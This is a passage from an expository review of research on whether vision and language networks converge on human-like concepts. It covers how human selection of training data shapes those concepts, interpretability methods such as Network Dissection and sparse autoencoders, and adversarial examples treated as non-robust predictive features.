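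The lower chance level in larger sets doesn't explain the drop in overlap between vision and language models, because pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still had overlaps of 0.35 to 0.62 in those sets. The overlap between vision and language stayed about the same when the neighbourhood grew with the set, so that it always contained the nearest 1% of items. Shi and colleagues agree that, with k fixed, a larger set tests agreement at a finer scale. In their tests, overlap between vision models fell too, but much more slowly than overlap between vision and language.

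To check whether the captions had left out too much, Koepke and colleagues used an AI model to write captions of up to 500 words for photographs from ImageNet, a large collection sorted into categories. Longer captions improved agreement between vision and language models, but the improvement stopped at 100 to 250 words. When the researchers ranked all pairs of photographs by distance, this agreement was only 51–58% as high as agreement between vision models. Within single categories, it was 77–85% as high. So the two kinds of model share some fine structure but arrange much of it differently.

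Koepke and colleagues also tested whether the trend with ability continues in newer language models. On reasoning benchmarks, it didn't. A line fitted to the older models predicted the newer models' overlap worse than guessing their average. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues, November 2026) found that whether the trend continues depends on the captions. The paper compared 21 language models with the vision model DINOv3 on several datasets, and measured ability with MMLU, a broad test of knowledge.

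| Captions | Correlation between MMLU score and overlap |
|---|---|
| DOCCI: long and detailed, written by people | 0.66 |
| DOCCI, shortened to about 10% of their length | 0.59 |
| WIT: short and noisy, from Wikipedia | 0.46 |
| CC3M: short, written by a model | 0.26 (not statistically significant) |

The shortened DOCCI captions did almost as well as the originals, so clean captions seem to matter more than long ones. With good captions, the overlap between vision and language reached just over 0.3, compared with about 0.5 for two models of the same kind. Herbst and colleagues used 1,024 pictures and ten neighbours, as the original study did, so their results support a trend in how well models agree on broad groupings and don't contradict the collapse that Koepke and colleagues found at finer scales.

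Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, tested whether a network uses the structure it shares with another, which overlap scores don't show. For each word or image category, they found the direction in a network's internal numbers that most increases the chance of that output. They then used fewer than 600 category names to fit a single rotation that maps these directions from a language model into image classifiers trained without text. When they added the rotated direction for a category left out of the fitting to a classifier's internal numbers, that category's score rose above almost all the others.

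This is good evidence that a fairly simple translation exists between the two networks, whereas Gideoni and colleagues could not align vision and language representations with a linear map. But the classifiers had learned to sort photographs into 1,000 categories that people had chosen and named, so the result is weak evidence about predictors trained without labels.

### People chose the pictures and the captions

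Random pairing can rule out chance as the explanation for shared neighbours, but it can't rule out a common human source. People usually photograph things they have words for, and they put those things in focus near the middle of the frame. Other people then choose some of the photographs for Wikipedia and write captions for them. A network that groups these pictures by appearance might arrive at human categories because photographers and editors had already done much of the sorting. Huh and colleagues also note that developers often try to build systems that resemble people, which could make their models resemble each other.

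Captions in the training data influence a network's concepts more directly. As one reader of *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* pointed out, training a system to predict the English captions of pictures pushes it to learn the concepts of English. DINOv2 learned without captions, so its overlap with language models is some evidence that a network can learn broad human groupings from pictures alone. But people chose what to photograph, so the overlap isn't evidence that a network would learn those groupings from a camera nobody had aimed.

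*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) also questions whether correlated representations are about the same thing. A part of a vision model that responds to dogs might represent dogs or fur against grass. The two mostly appear together in ordinary photographs, so a comparison based on those photographs can't easily distinguish them.

Overlap is also an indirect test for human-like concepts, because it compares two models rather than a model and a person. Two weather models could group their data identically, in ways no meteorologist has thought of. And a low score doesn't mean that a model's concepts are strange. If a vision model groups cars by pose and a language model groups them by make, they may have no neighbours in common, but people can easily understand both groupings.

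## How human choices enter camera footage, sensor logs and simulations

People choose what to photograph, which recordings to keep, how to alter them and which of several trained networks to release. They also choose what to simulate and what to measure with sensors. Any of these choices can make a network's concepts more human-like, even if the network never receives text.

### What people film

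The video model in *V-JEPA 2* learned from five collections, three of which people had already sorted into named classes. One of the three, Kinetics, consists of ten-second clips of 710 kinds of action, such as kayaking and ironing, according to *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* (2025). Another, Something-Something, has shorter clips of simple movements, such as throwing something. The third, ImageNet, consists of still photographs. The other two collections are tutorials and general videos from YouTube.

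Although the model never received the class names, its training data included clips that each showed a recognisable action from start to finish. Kinetics and Something-Something make up only about 780 of the more than one million hours of video. However, the researchers set by hand how often to sample each collection, and 49% of the samples came from these two and ImageNet.

People also choose where the camera goes. When the researchers used the model to control a robot arm, they tried several camera positions and kept the one that worked best. The model's errors about the direction of the arm's movements depended on the camera's position.

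### Which recordings people keep

To train the vision model described in *DINOv2*, Oquab, Darcet and colleagues (2023) gathered more than a billion images from the web, then used a network to find the ones that looked most like images in existing collections, many of which people had labelled. The search compared only the pictures, not the labels. Still, about 79% of the 142 million images in the final set either came from ImageNet or were included because they resembled an ImageNet photograph. The rest included a million matches each for collections of pets, cars, flowers and aircraft.

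*V-JEPA 2* describes a similar selection from general YouTube videos. The researchers split the videos into 316 million scenes and grouped these by appearance into 1.5 million clusters. They kept only clusters that matched at least one video from four labelled collections of human actions, which left about 210,000 clusters and 115 million scenes. They compared the scenes using DINOv2, so ImageNet influenced this selection as well.

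This kind of selection matters because training favors a distinction in proportion to how often it improves predictions. Suppose that telling dog breeds apart lowers a network's prediction error by 0.1 bits on each picture of a dog. If 1% of the pictures show dogs, the average reduction is 0.001 bits per picture. If selection raises the share to 20%, the average reduction is 0.02 bits, so training favors representing breeds 20 times as strongly.

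Language can directly affect which footage is selected. *BabyVLM-V2* (2025) kept only those clips from children's head cameras in which speech matched the video closely enough, according to a model that compares video with text. This left 138 of 478 hours.

### How people crop and alter images

Many vision networks learn by comparing altered copies of pictures. For two copies x and x⁺ of one picture, and copies x⁻ of other pictures, a common method minimises

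L = −log [exp(s(x, x⁺)/τ) / (exp(s(x, x⁺)/τ) + Σ exp(s(x, x⁻)/τ))]

where s is the similarity between two representations and τ is a constant. The loss is low when the network gives x and x⁺ similar representations and gives the other pictures different ones. People choose the alterations, which usually include random crops, mirror images, blurring and changes of colour. The network therefore learns to ignore differences that people have decided are unimportant.

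Purushwalkam and Gupta (2020) pointed out in *Demystifying Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning* that training a network to represent two random crops of a photograph alike makes sense only for certain photographs. Two crops of a picture of one dog will probably show parts of the same dog. In a picture of a living room, one crop might contain a sofa and the other a table, and the network would still learn to represent them alike. ImageNet photographs usually avoid this problem because they have a single object near the middle.

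To test how much this matters, the researchers trained networks on three sets of roughly 118,000 images. The first set contained whole scenes from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs. The second contained single objects cut out of those scenes, using boxes that people had drawn. The third was a sample of ImageNet. The researchers then measured how well a simple classifier could identify objects from each network's representations.

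| Training images | Score on whole photographs | Score on single objects |
|---|---|---|
| COCO scenes | 64.4 | 71.9 |
| Objects cut out of COCO scenes | 59.6 | 75.3 |
| ImageNet photographs | 62.3 | 73.9 |

The network trained on scenes did best on whole photographs, where the surroundings give clues to what is present. It did worst on single objects, but only by two to three points. Framing seems to help a network separate objects from their surroundings, but here it accounts for a small part of the score. DINOv2 also learns from pairs of crops, but *V-JEPA 2* fills in hidden parts of a video, so it doesn't need two crops to show the same thing.

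### How an encoder compresses the footage

Video takes up a lot of space, so researchers often compress it with an encoder before passing it to the main network. In *Mid-Training Language Models on Raw Video*, Hwang, Shen and colleagues (2026) continued training a small language model, Qwen3-1.7B, on seven million YouTube clips without captions. An encoder called SigLIP turned each frame into about 576 lists of numbers, and the language model learned to predict the next list. This raised its average score on ten image benchmarks by 5.1 points, and training it to predict captions instead gave no further benefit.

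But SigLIP had previously learned to match pictures with their captions. The language model was therefore predicting a code first learned from captions, although SigLIP continued to change slowly during the new training. As a result, captions had already influenced which details of the footage were easy to predict, even though the footage itself had no captions.

Researchers can avoid this by training the encoder on the footage itself. *V-JEPA 2*, for example, takes its prediction targets from a slowly updated copy of its own encoder.

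### What people measure or simulate

GraphCast, the weather model mentioned earlier, learned from ERA5, a record of the world's past weather from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. Weather stations, balloons and satellites don't measure every place at every hour. The centre therefore combines their readings with short forecasts from a physics model, whose equations people wrote. In the simplest case, with one forecast F and one observation O of the same temperature, the recorded value is

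T = F + K(O − F), where K = σ_F² / (σ_F² + σ_O²)

and σ_F and σ_O are the typical errors of the forecast and the observation. Suppose the forecast is 10°C with a typical error of 1°C, and a thermometer reads 13°C with a typical error of 2°C. Then K is 0.2 and the record shows 10.6°C, which is much closer to the forecast than to the thermometer. Far from any observation, the record is little more than a forecast. A network trained on ERA5 therefore learns partly from the atmosphere and partly from a human theory of it.

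Meteorologists also chose the quantities in the data, such as temperature, wind and humidity. Finding "temperature" inside GraphCast would show very little, because temperature is one of its inputs. "Tropical cyclone" is a better test, since no variable in the data has that name.

Sensor logs involve fewer human choices. An engineer who puts a vibration sensor on a pump decides where to attach it and how often to take a reading. At 1,000 readings a second, the log can't properly represent vibrations faster than 500 cycles a second. Once the engineer has made these choices, the sensor records whatever happens, whether or not anyone would find it interesting or have a word for it.

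### Which network people release

During the main phase of training *V-JEPA 2*, researchers checked its scores on three labelled tests, including ImageNet, every 60,000 steps and continued until the scores levelled off or fell. Oquab and colleagues write that most self-supervised methods were developed with ImageNet scores as a "debugging signal". They made ten changes to an earlier method while tracking the effect on ImageNet accuracy, which rose from 74.5% to 82.0% on one version of the test.

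Little information enters this way. Choosing the best of eight networks conveys at most three bits about the labels, far too few to specify what a dog is. But the choice can favour a network that already separates dogs from cats over one that predicts equally well and groups animals differently.

### Training on images that nobody selected

To test the effect of selection, Oquab and colleagues trained one network on their selected images and another on 142 million images drawn at random from the same web collection. They then fitted simple classifiers to each network's representations. Without selection, accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 85.8% to 83.3%, and accuracy at recognising types of place was almost unchanged. But accuracy at identifying species in one collection of wildlife photographs fell from 82.3% to 68.0%. The choice of images therefore affected the network's ability to identify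 species more than its ability to recognise broad categories.

In *V-JEPA 2*, selecting the YouTube scenes improved a smaller model's scores by 3.3, 2.2 and 1.7 points on tests from three of the collections that had guided the selection. The improvement was only 0.2 points on ImageNet, which hadn't guided it directly. For a model about three times as large, the first three gains shrank to 2.0, 1.2 and 1.4 points and the ImageNet gain disappeared. Selection therefore mostly helped with the distinctions it was designed around. In a longer run on a mixture of sources, though, the model trained with unselected YouTube scenes eventually stopped improving, while the one trained with selected scenes continued to improve.

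People still chose to take all these pictures and put them online. To remove those choices as well, some researchers have used footage from cameras worn by small children.

### Video from children's head cameras

The SAYCam collection contains 472 hours of video from three children, recorded for a couple of hours a week between the ages of about 6 and 32 months. Orhan, Gupta and Lake (2020), in *Self-supervised learning through the eyes of a child*, found that networks could learn high-level visual categories from this video without labels. Orhan and Lake (2023), in *Learning high-level visual representations from a child's perspective without strong inductive biases*, compared SAYCam with other footage. They trained networks of the same design on different data, tested them on nine tasks that involved recognising and locating things, and expressed the scores as a percentage of the score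 of a network trained on all of ImageNet.

| Training data | Average score relative to ImageNet |
|---|---|
| About 200 hours from one child | 70% |
| 200 hours from adults' head cameras (Ego4D) | 66% |
| 200 hours of Kinetics clips | 75% |
| None | 19% |

Training on the child's video gave a 51-point advantage over no training, and training instead on clips that people had chosen to show particular actions gave only five points more. The network trained on the child's video also grouped dogs, birds, vehicles and food into rough clusters without labels. This is good evidence that networks can learn many broad human categories from footage that nobody selected for its content.

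The network was worse at separating objects from their backgrounds. Orhan and Lake found the same weakness in networks trained on small samples of ImageNet, so the cause may be a lack of varied backgrounds rather than of careful framing.

A different kind of network did well at finding objects. In *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners*, Aw, Kotar and colleagues (2026) trained it on 868 hours of video from 34 children, in a collection called BabyView. The network predicts a video frame from one a fraction of a second earlier, plus a random 10% of the later frame. To find an object, the researchers shift one small patch of it and calculate which other pixels the network predicts will move with it. On a test of separating objects, this method was about as accurate as some systems trained on outlines drawn by people. The network also identified which of two points was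 further away with over 90% accuracy. A version trained on 132 hours from one child did about as well on most tasks. But Aw and colleagues didn't address how a network could learn named categories.

Results on physical events are less clear. *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* (2025) trained V-JEPA, the predecessor of *V-JEPA 2*, on SAYCam and tested whether its prediction error was higher for physically impossible videos than for possible ones. Xu and Cai (2026) re-examined this network in *Probing Where Surprise Happens*. On one set of tests, about whether objects move along continuous paths, its accuracy was about 80% when they averaged the error over the whole picture, but 54% when they measured it only where the impossible event happened. The same change raised the accuracy of a V-JEPA model trained on two million selected videos from about 68% to 73%. That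 model was also much larger and was trained on about 590 times as many clips, so the difference may have nothing to do with selection.

Human choices shape even the footage from a child's camera. In the study behind *A solution to generalized learning from small training sets* (2025), parents attached and operated the cameras. Adults also arrange the rooms and hand over the toys. Children do some of the framing themselves, as about 80% of their gaze falls within 20 degrees of the centre of the image. *Toddlers' Active Gaze Behavior Supports Self-Supervised Object Learning* (2024) compared video cropped around the points where toddlers were looking with video cropped around random points, and concluded that toddlers' gaze helps networks learn about objects.

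### From captioned photographs to sensor logs

Lin, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *EgoBabyVLM*, measured how closely words match the pictures they accompany, which is one kind of human influence. They used an existing model to score how well pictures matched their own words and how well they matched randomly chosen words. Their measure is 0 if the two sets of scores have the same distribution and 1 if they don't overlap. Captioned photographs scored 0.92, tutorials 0.19, adults' head-camera videos 0.02 and children's 0.01.

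This measure doesn't cover silent data, so the fuller ordering below, from most to least shaped by people, is partly a matter of judgement.

| Data | What people select | What people name |
|---|---|---|
| Captioned photographs | Subject, framing, which pictures to keep | The contents of each picture |
| ImageNet and Kinetics | Subject, framing, which examples to keep | One class per example |
| Tutorials | What to demonstrate and how to film it | Some of what appears, in speech |
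| Unselected web images | What to photograph and post | Nothing, if the text is removed |
| ERA5 and other simulations | Variables, equations, level of detail | Every variable |
| Head-camera video | When to record, what is in the home | A little, in speech |
| Machine sensor logs | What to measure, where and how often | The measured quantity |

The extent of human choice is hardest to judge in simulations. People name every variable in the ERA5 climate dataset, but it covers the whole globe hour by hour, so nobody selects the interesting moments.

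### Selecting a scene and naming what is in it

These human choices make the contrast between text and raw data less sharp. The head-camera studies support the argument that the structure of the world leads predictors to human-like concepts better than networks trained on Kinetics or ImageNet do, at least for broad visual categories.

But selecting photographs conveys much less about human concepts than naming what they show. Lin and colleagues showed this by training networks on the same photographs several times, each time with more of the captions attached to the wrong pictures. With correct captions, one type of network scored 66.5% on a test of matching words and sentences to pictures, where guessing gives 50%. With every caption shuffled, it scored 48.8%. Its vision component, which also learned from the pictures alone, still scored about 66% on object recognition, the same as before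 it had any captions.

Videos recorded from a child's viewpoint contain some naming, because adults talk to the child. In 2024, Vong and colleagues trained a network on 61 hours of video from one SAYCam child, along with transcripts of the speech. According to *Continual Visual and Verbal Learning Through a Child's Egocentric Input* (2026), the network learned to match words with objects, including new examples of those objects. *On the robustness of modeling grounded word learning* (2025) extended the work to all three SAYCam children, with about seven times as much transcribed data. Lin and colleagues found much weaker learning in a broader test, in which the best network trained on BabyView scored 53.6%. Their networks compared each utterance only with frames from the same moment, but speech around a child often refers to something out of view.

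A network can learn from captions where people separate one category from another. Selecting many dog photographs for training pushes the network to represent dogs in detail, but without captions it could still group them by pose or background.

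## Object and part detectors in vision networks with and without labels

To find out whether a network groups photographs by dog or by background, researchers can look at what its individual parts respond to. In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) developed a way to measure this. They studied convolutional networks, in which each unit repeats one small calculation across a picture and produces a coarse map of how active it is in each place.

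### Matching units to labelled regions

Bau and colleagues first put together a collection of pictures labelled with nearly 1,200 concepts, including objects, parts, materials, textures and colours. Every concept had an English name, and for most of them the labels marked exactly which pixels belonged to it. The method then has five steps:

1. Run all the pictures through the network and record how active a unit is at each position.
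2. Find the threshold that the unit exceeds at only 0.5% of positions.
3. Enlarge each map to the size of its picture, and mark the region M where the unit exceeds the threshold.
4. For each concept, compare M with the labelled region L, adding up pixels over all the pictures: IoU = Σ |M ∩ L| / Σ |M ∪ L|
5. If the best-matching concept scores above 0.04, call the unit a detector for that concept.

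IoU stands for intersection over union. It is 0 if the two regions never overlap and 1 if they are identical.

Suppose the pictures contain a million pixels, of which 4,000 show lamps. The unit's marked region then covers 5,000 pixels. If 1,500 of these are on lamps, the union is 5,000 + 4,000 − 1,500 = 7,500 pixels and the IoU is 0.2, so the unit counts as a lamp detector. It would also pass with just 347 pixels on lamps and the other 93% of its marked region elsewhere, though that is still far more than the 20 or so lamp pixels expected by chance. The threshold also rules out detectors for very common things. If sky covered more than 125,000 pixels, no unit could pass as a sky detector, even if its whole marked region were sky.

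Changing the cut-off changed the number of detectors but not how the networks ranked. The researchers also asked people to check the labels for one network that had learned to classify places. People accepted 71% of the method's labels for the units they could interpret in the network's last convolutional layer, compared with 91% of labels written by other people. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017), a longer version of the study, reported that people accepted 75% of the object labels in this layer but 39% of the texture labels.

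Training produced readable units even though the network could do its task almost as well without them. When Bau and colleagues replaced the 256 units in this layer with 256 random mixtures of them, much like the scrambled code for the diamond, the number of concepts with a detector fell by 80%. Zhou and colleagues retrained the later layers on such a scrambled code, and the network classified 51.7% of places correctly, compared with 51.9% with the original code.

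### The comparison in 2017

Zhou and colleagues applied the method to 12 self-supervised networks. Nearly all of them used AlexNet, the same basic design as some of the networks trained on labels. The self-supervised networks' tasks included colouring black-and-white photographs, solving jigsaw puzzles made from pictures, putting video frames in order and predicting the sounds that go with a scene.

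The networks trained on labels had many object detectors, as did a network trained from scratch to write captions. The self-supervised networks had many texture detectors but few object detectors. These results seem to support the view that networks get object concepts from human descriptions.

But networks also learned to detect objects that their labels didn't name. Networks that learned to classify places, such as kitchens and coasts, had more detectors than networks that learned to classify objects. One unit in a place classifier detected table lamps, presumably because lamps help distinguish kinds of rooms.

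The self-supervised networks' units also reflected their tasks. The network that coloured photographs had almost no colour detectors, since its input had no colour. The one that predicted sounds had some detectors for people and cars, which make distinctive sounds. Bau and colleagues suggested that recognising textures may be enough for tasks such as colouring. Representations from the self-supervised networks of the time were also much less useful for standard classification tests. The shortage of object detectors may therefore have resulted from weak training tasks, which later methods could improve on.

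### Object outlines and the dictionaries of DINOv2

In 2021, Mathilde Caron and colleagues introduced DINO, a self-supervised network that learned to give matching representations to different crops of the same photograph. Its attention maps show which parts of a picture contribute most to the network's summary of it. These maps traced the outlines of objects more clearly than the maps of a similar network trained on labels did. DINO was trained on ImageNet, where people had framed most pictures around a single object, but its training data did not mark the objects' outlines.

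Its successor, DINOv2, learned from a larger set of images, most chosen because they resembled images in labelled collections. Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Into the Rabbit Hull*, used a sparse autoencoder to extract a dictionary of 32,000 items from DINOv2's representations. DINOv2 divides a picture into small square patches, and the autoencoder described each patch using about eight items, which reproduced more than 88% of the variation in those representations. The researchers then fitted simple classifiers for several tasks and calculated how much each item contributed to the results.

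The most important items for recognising animals and other things included objects and their parts. But for several categories, including rabbits, foxes and cats, one of the top three items was active almost everywhere except on the animal. Fel and colleagues call these "Elsewhere" items. For a rabbit, such an item roughly means "there is a rabbit in this picture, but not here". These items stop being active when the researchers cover up the animal, so they aren't simply background detectors.

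Network Dissection would give such an item a score of about zero for "rabbit", and might label it "grass". English has no word for what the item represents, but a short sentence can explain it, so people can easily understand some concepts that they have no word for.

Other items were more familiar. The 50 most important items for separating objects from their surroundings were all active along edges. To judge distance, the network used perspective lines, shadows and changes in texture, which vision scientists had already identified as cues people use. Hundreds of items appeared only in "registers", extra slots that don't belong to any patch. These seemed to represent properties of the whole picture, such as lighting, motion blur and lens distortion. Fel and colleagues identified these groups largely by looking at examples, so the descriptions are partly a matter of judgement.

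### What captions add and leave out

In *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025) built one dictionary of 6,144 items for DINOv2, SigLIP (which learned from captions) and a network trained on ImageNet labels. The items active in any one network had to reconstruct the representations of all three. More than 1,000 items were active about equally often in each network, and few were active almost only in one.

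Some of the features found only in DINOv2 responded to geometry, such as lines that converge in the distance, scenes viewed at an angle, ground that slopes upwards, or the tops of boxes. People have words for all these things but rarely mention them in captions, which may be why the caption-trained network lacked them. Thasarathan and colleagues instead point to DINOv2's training, which involved matching different crops and filling in hidden patches. They give only a few examples, but these suggest that training without captions can add concepts people understand.

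Captions seem to help networks connect things that look different. Sonthalia, Uselis and Oh (2026), in *Do vision models know that three is three?*, studied how 46 vision networks represent ten changes, such as from two to three. For that change, they used pictures of dots, raised fingers, handwritten digits and computer-generated spheres. Within each kind, they paired pictures of two with similar pictures of three and averaged the differences between each network's representations of them. The average was a direction for "one more", which they could test on the other kinds of picture.

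The networks had a consistent direction within one kind of picture in 99.1% of the tests, but a direction found in one kind matched the changes in another in only 52.2%. The table shows how many of the 12 possible transfers between kinds of picture did better than chance for each of four networks, including CLIP, which learned to match pictures with captions. For the second change, the four kinds were carpets, kitchens, pools and rooms.

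| Network | Training | Two to three | Clean to dirty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised ViT | Category labels | 4 | 1 |
| MAE | Filling in hidden parts of pictures | 2 | 7 |
| DINOv3 | Self-supervised | 6 | 5 |
| CLIP | Captions | 12 | 11 |

DINOv3's six successes were all the transfers among dots, fingers and spheres, and none involved handwritten digits. The numeral 3 doesn't look like three of anything, and only a human convention connects them, so if the argument from human text is right, a network without captions should fail here. The pattern fits that argument well, although these networks also learned from different pictures, which could account for some of the gap. For the change from dog to horse, by contrast, directions transferred between styles such as photographs and sketches in 99.3% of the tests across all 46 networks. An animal's shape stays much the same across styles, so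 a network can make this connection without language.

### What 162 vision models share

Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, compared many more networks without starting from a list of concepts. They gave 162 networks the same 22,248 photographs, with 12 photographs of each of 1,854 kinds of object. For each network, they calculated the similarity S between every pair of photographs. They then looked for a table W of numbers, none of them negative, with a row for each photograph and 50 columns, such that

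S ≈ WWᵀ

So two photographs are similar if they have high numbers in the same columns. Suppose one column corresponds to food and another to redness. If a strawberry has the numbers (0.6, 0.7), bread (0.8, 0) and a fire engine (0, 0.9), the strawberry has a similarity of 0.48 to the bread and 0.63 to the fire engine, while the bread and the fire engine have a similarity of 0. The researchers call each column a dimension. There were 50 dimensions for each network and 8,100 altogether.

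To measure how widely networks shared a dimension, they matched each network's columns one to one with those of every other network and calculated the squared cosine similarity of each pair. They averaged this over the other 161 networks and corrected for chance. A score of 1 would mean that a dimension reappeared exactly in every network. The highest score was 0.54, while repeated analyses of the same network typically agreed at 0.84. Even the most widely shared dimensions therefore varied quite a lot between networks.

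For each of 1,059 representative dimensions, people then looked at the 64 photographs with the highest numbers and decided whether these had a common meaning, a common appearance, both or neither. They chose "neither" for 78% of the least shared dimensions but only 4% of the most shared. For 80% of the most shared, they saw a common meaning, with or without a common appearance. Raters typically agreed with the majority only about two-thirds of the time, but the difference between 78% and 4% is so large that it is unlikely to be due to chance.

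Mahner and colleagues removed each dimension in turn and measured how much worse the rest reproduced the network's similarities. The size of the loss had almost no correlation (0.01) with how widely networks shared the dimension. The least shared dimensions, which people mostly couldn't interpret, therefore accounted for as much of a network's own similarity structure as the dimensions people could interpret.

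Thasarathan and colleagues found instead that the most important items in their dictionary were also the most widely shared. But they trained the dictionary to reconstruct all three networks at once, which favours shared items. Items that are often active will also tend to score high on both their measures. Mahner and colleagues analysed each network separately, so their result is better evidence about what a single network contains.

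Differences in training explained little about which dimensions networks shared. Neither a network's size nor its accuracy on ImageNet was correlated with its average score. Among ten self-supervised networks of the same design, those that learned by comparing altered pictures scored higher than those trained on other tasks, but the difference wasn't statistically significant after correction. Among nine networks trained with captions, without them or with both methods, those trained only with captions scored lowest, but this difference wasn't significant either. These groups were too small to rule out a substantial effect.

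The task did matter in a third comparison, among networks that had the same design and learned from the same pictures. Those that classified objects or scenes had the most widely shared dimensions, and those with tasks such as removing noise had the least widely shared. All of them scored well below the typical network in the study. None of the three comparisons directly tested networks trained with labels against networks trained without them.

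These results seem to favour the argument from the structure of the world, since the dimensions that different networks share are mostly ones people recognise. However, most of the 162 networks had learned from human labels, which could be why they agreed. The photographs also came in named categories, which made dimensions matching those categories more likely to appear. Mahner and colleagues acknowledge that their networks were mostly built for tasks people find useful, and that their pictures show everyday objects.

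Their results for monkeys are harder to attribute to labels, because macaques don't learn categories from captions. Networks with more widely shared dimensions were better at predicting activity in a part of the macaque brain that responds to objects (the correlation was 0.74). But macaques have visual systems much like ours, so the result could reflect shared biology as well as a shared world.

### The limits of human labels

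Network Dissection counts a unit as a detector only if it matches a concept on the list. Bau and colleagues point out that a unit that detects a concept missing from the list would score badly, even if people would recognise the concept at once. A unit that detects a concept no person has ever had would also score badly. A low count of detectors could therefore mean that a network has no clear concepts, that its concepts are missing from the list, or that it spreads each concept over many units.

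The method can also give a misleading name to a unit that passes. It labelled one unit "chequered", but people who looked at the unit thought it detected windows. If a unit responded to something without a name, the method would still give it the nearest label that scored above the cut-off.

Sparse autoencoders find items without using a list, but the items depend partly on chance. In *Archetypal SAE*, Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025) trained the same kind of autoencoder on DINOv2 several times, changing only the random starting point, and only about half the items reappeared. The 32,000-item dictionary comes from a more stable method they developed in response. Thasarathan and colleagues used an ordinary autoencoder, and only 26% of their items for DINOv2 closely matched an item in a dictionary made for DINOv2 alone.

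Researchers also disagree about how to tell whether an item is interpretable. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues, 2026) adapts a test from research on language models. An AI model captions each square of a 4 by 4 grid over each picture. A language model receives the captions and an item's activity for five pictures, guesses what the item represents, and uses this guess to predict the item's activity in other pictures. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activity.

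The average score ranged from 0.02 to 0.43 across 27 combinations of autoencoder, network and picture collection, although every autoencoder reproduced the network's representations well. The scores did not correlate strongly with another measure of interpretability, which is whether the pictures that activate an item resemble each other. Chiaburu and colleagues note that captions leave out visual detail, so a low score may be due to the captions rather than the item. This is a serious problem for finding unfamiliar concepts, because an item for something missing from the captions will score badly however consistent it is.

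In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) used a stricter test. They matched dictionary items with labelled features of birds, then edited photographs to change one feature at a time, such as turning a plain breast into a spotted one. An item that represents spots should become active after that edit. For one common type of autoencoder applied to CLIP, larger dictionaries matched the labels better, up to about 2,000 items, but responded much worse to the edits. So some of the apparent matches must have depended on other things that tend to occur with the labelled feature.

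Simple probes trained on the same representations identified the features much better than any of the dictionaries. A concept's absence from a dictionary is therefore weak evidence that the network lacks the concept. But neither probes nor edited photographs can reveal a distinction that nobody has thought of.

The best candidates for such distinctions are the dimensions that raters in the 162-model study couldn't interpret. Some may be artefacts. For instance, a dimension could combine several ordinary concepts and so look meaningless to anyone who sees only its top 64 photographs. Mahner and colleagues got similar results with different numbers of dimensions, which makes this less likely to be the whole explanation, but they accept that their method can't separate every feature a network stores. Researchers could test whether the network uses an uninterpretable dimension by changing it,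 as Radford's team did with the sentiment neuron.

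## Visual features that predict well but that people do not use

Some patterns that people can't see help networks classify pictures correctly. Much of the evidence comes from adversarial examples, which are pictures that a network misclassifies after changes too small for people to notice. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that these errors can come from real patterns in the data that predict an object's category well but mean nothing to people. Researchers had previously tended to treat the errors as flaws in the networks.

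### Useful features and robust features

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function f that turns a picture x into a number, such as a measure of how furry something looks. They consider two categories, with labels y = +1 and y = −1, and scale each feature to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. A feature is useful if it is correlated with the label:

E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

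where E is the average over pictures. A useful feature is also robust if it stays useful when an adversary makes the most damaging change δ from some permitted set, such as changes too small to see:

E[min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

Suppose dogs have the label +1 and cats −1, and two features each take the value +1 or −1 and match the label in 90% of pictures. Both have a usefulness of 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. The first depends on the shape of the ears, which an invisible change to the picture can't alter, so its usefulness stays at 0.8 when an adversary makes such changes. The second depends on a faint pattern of pixels that an invisible change can reverse, so an adversary can make it wrong in every picture and lower its usefulness to −1. Ordinary training favours both features equally, because it rewards only correct predictions on unaltered pictures.

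### Learning from pictures with the wrong labels

To test whether networks learn such features from real photographs, the researchers built a training set that looked mislabelled. For example, they altered a picture of a dog imperceptibly until an ordinary network classified it as a cat, and then labelled it "cat". They trained new networks on these pictures alone and tested them on normal pictures with correct labels.

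In one version, they chose each picture's new category at random. In another, they replaced each category with a fixed wrong one, for example by labeling every dog "cat". They used CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten categories, and a simplified version of ImageNet.

| Training pictures | Accuracy on normal CIFAR-10 pictures | Accuracy on normal ImageNet pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Original pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
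| Altered, with random new labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, with fixed wrong labels | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The last row is the most striking, because a network that relied on what people can see would have learned to call dogs cats and got almost every normal picture wrong. Random guessing would get 10% right on CIFAR-10. The network must therefore have learned from the invisible changes, and the patterns in those changes must also occur in normal pictures.

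Different networks seem to learn similar patterns in the data. Researchers trained five network designs on pictures altered to fool a network called ResNet-50. The designs that learned most from these pictures were also fooled most often by ResNet-50's adversarial examples. This similarity between networks partly supports the argument from the structure of the world, but people don't use the patterns the networks learned.

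### Other explanations of adversarial examples

Not every adversarial example works this way. Preetum Nakkiran constructed some that don't fool other networks and can't be used to train a good classifier, and Ilyas and colleagues accept that adversarial examples can have several causes. In the version of the experiment with random labels, Gabriel Goh found that visible features carried a little information about the labels, which could account for a small part of the accuracy. This can't explain the results with fixed wrong labels, because there the visible features pointed to the wrong answer.

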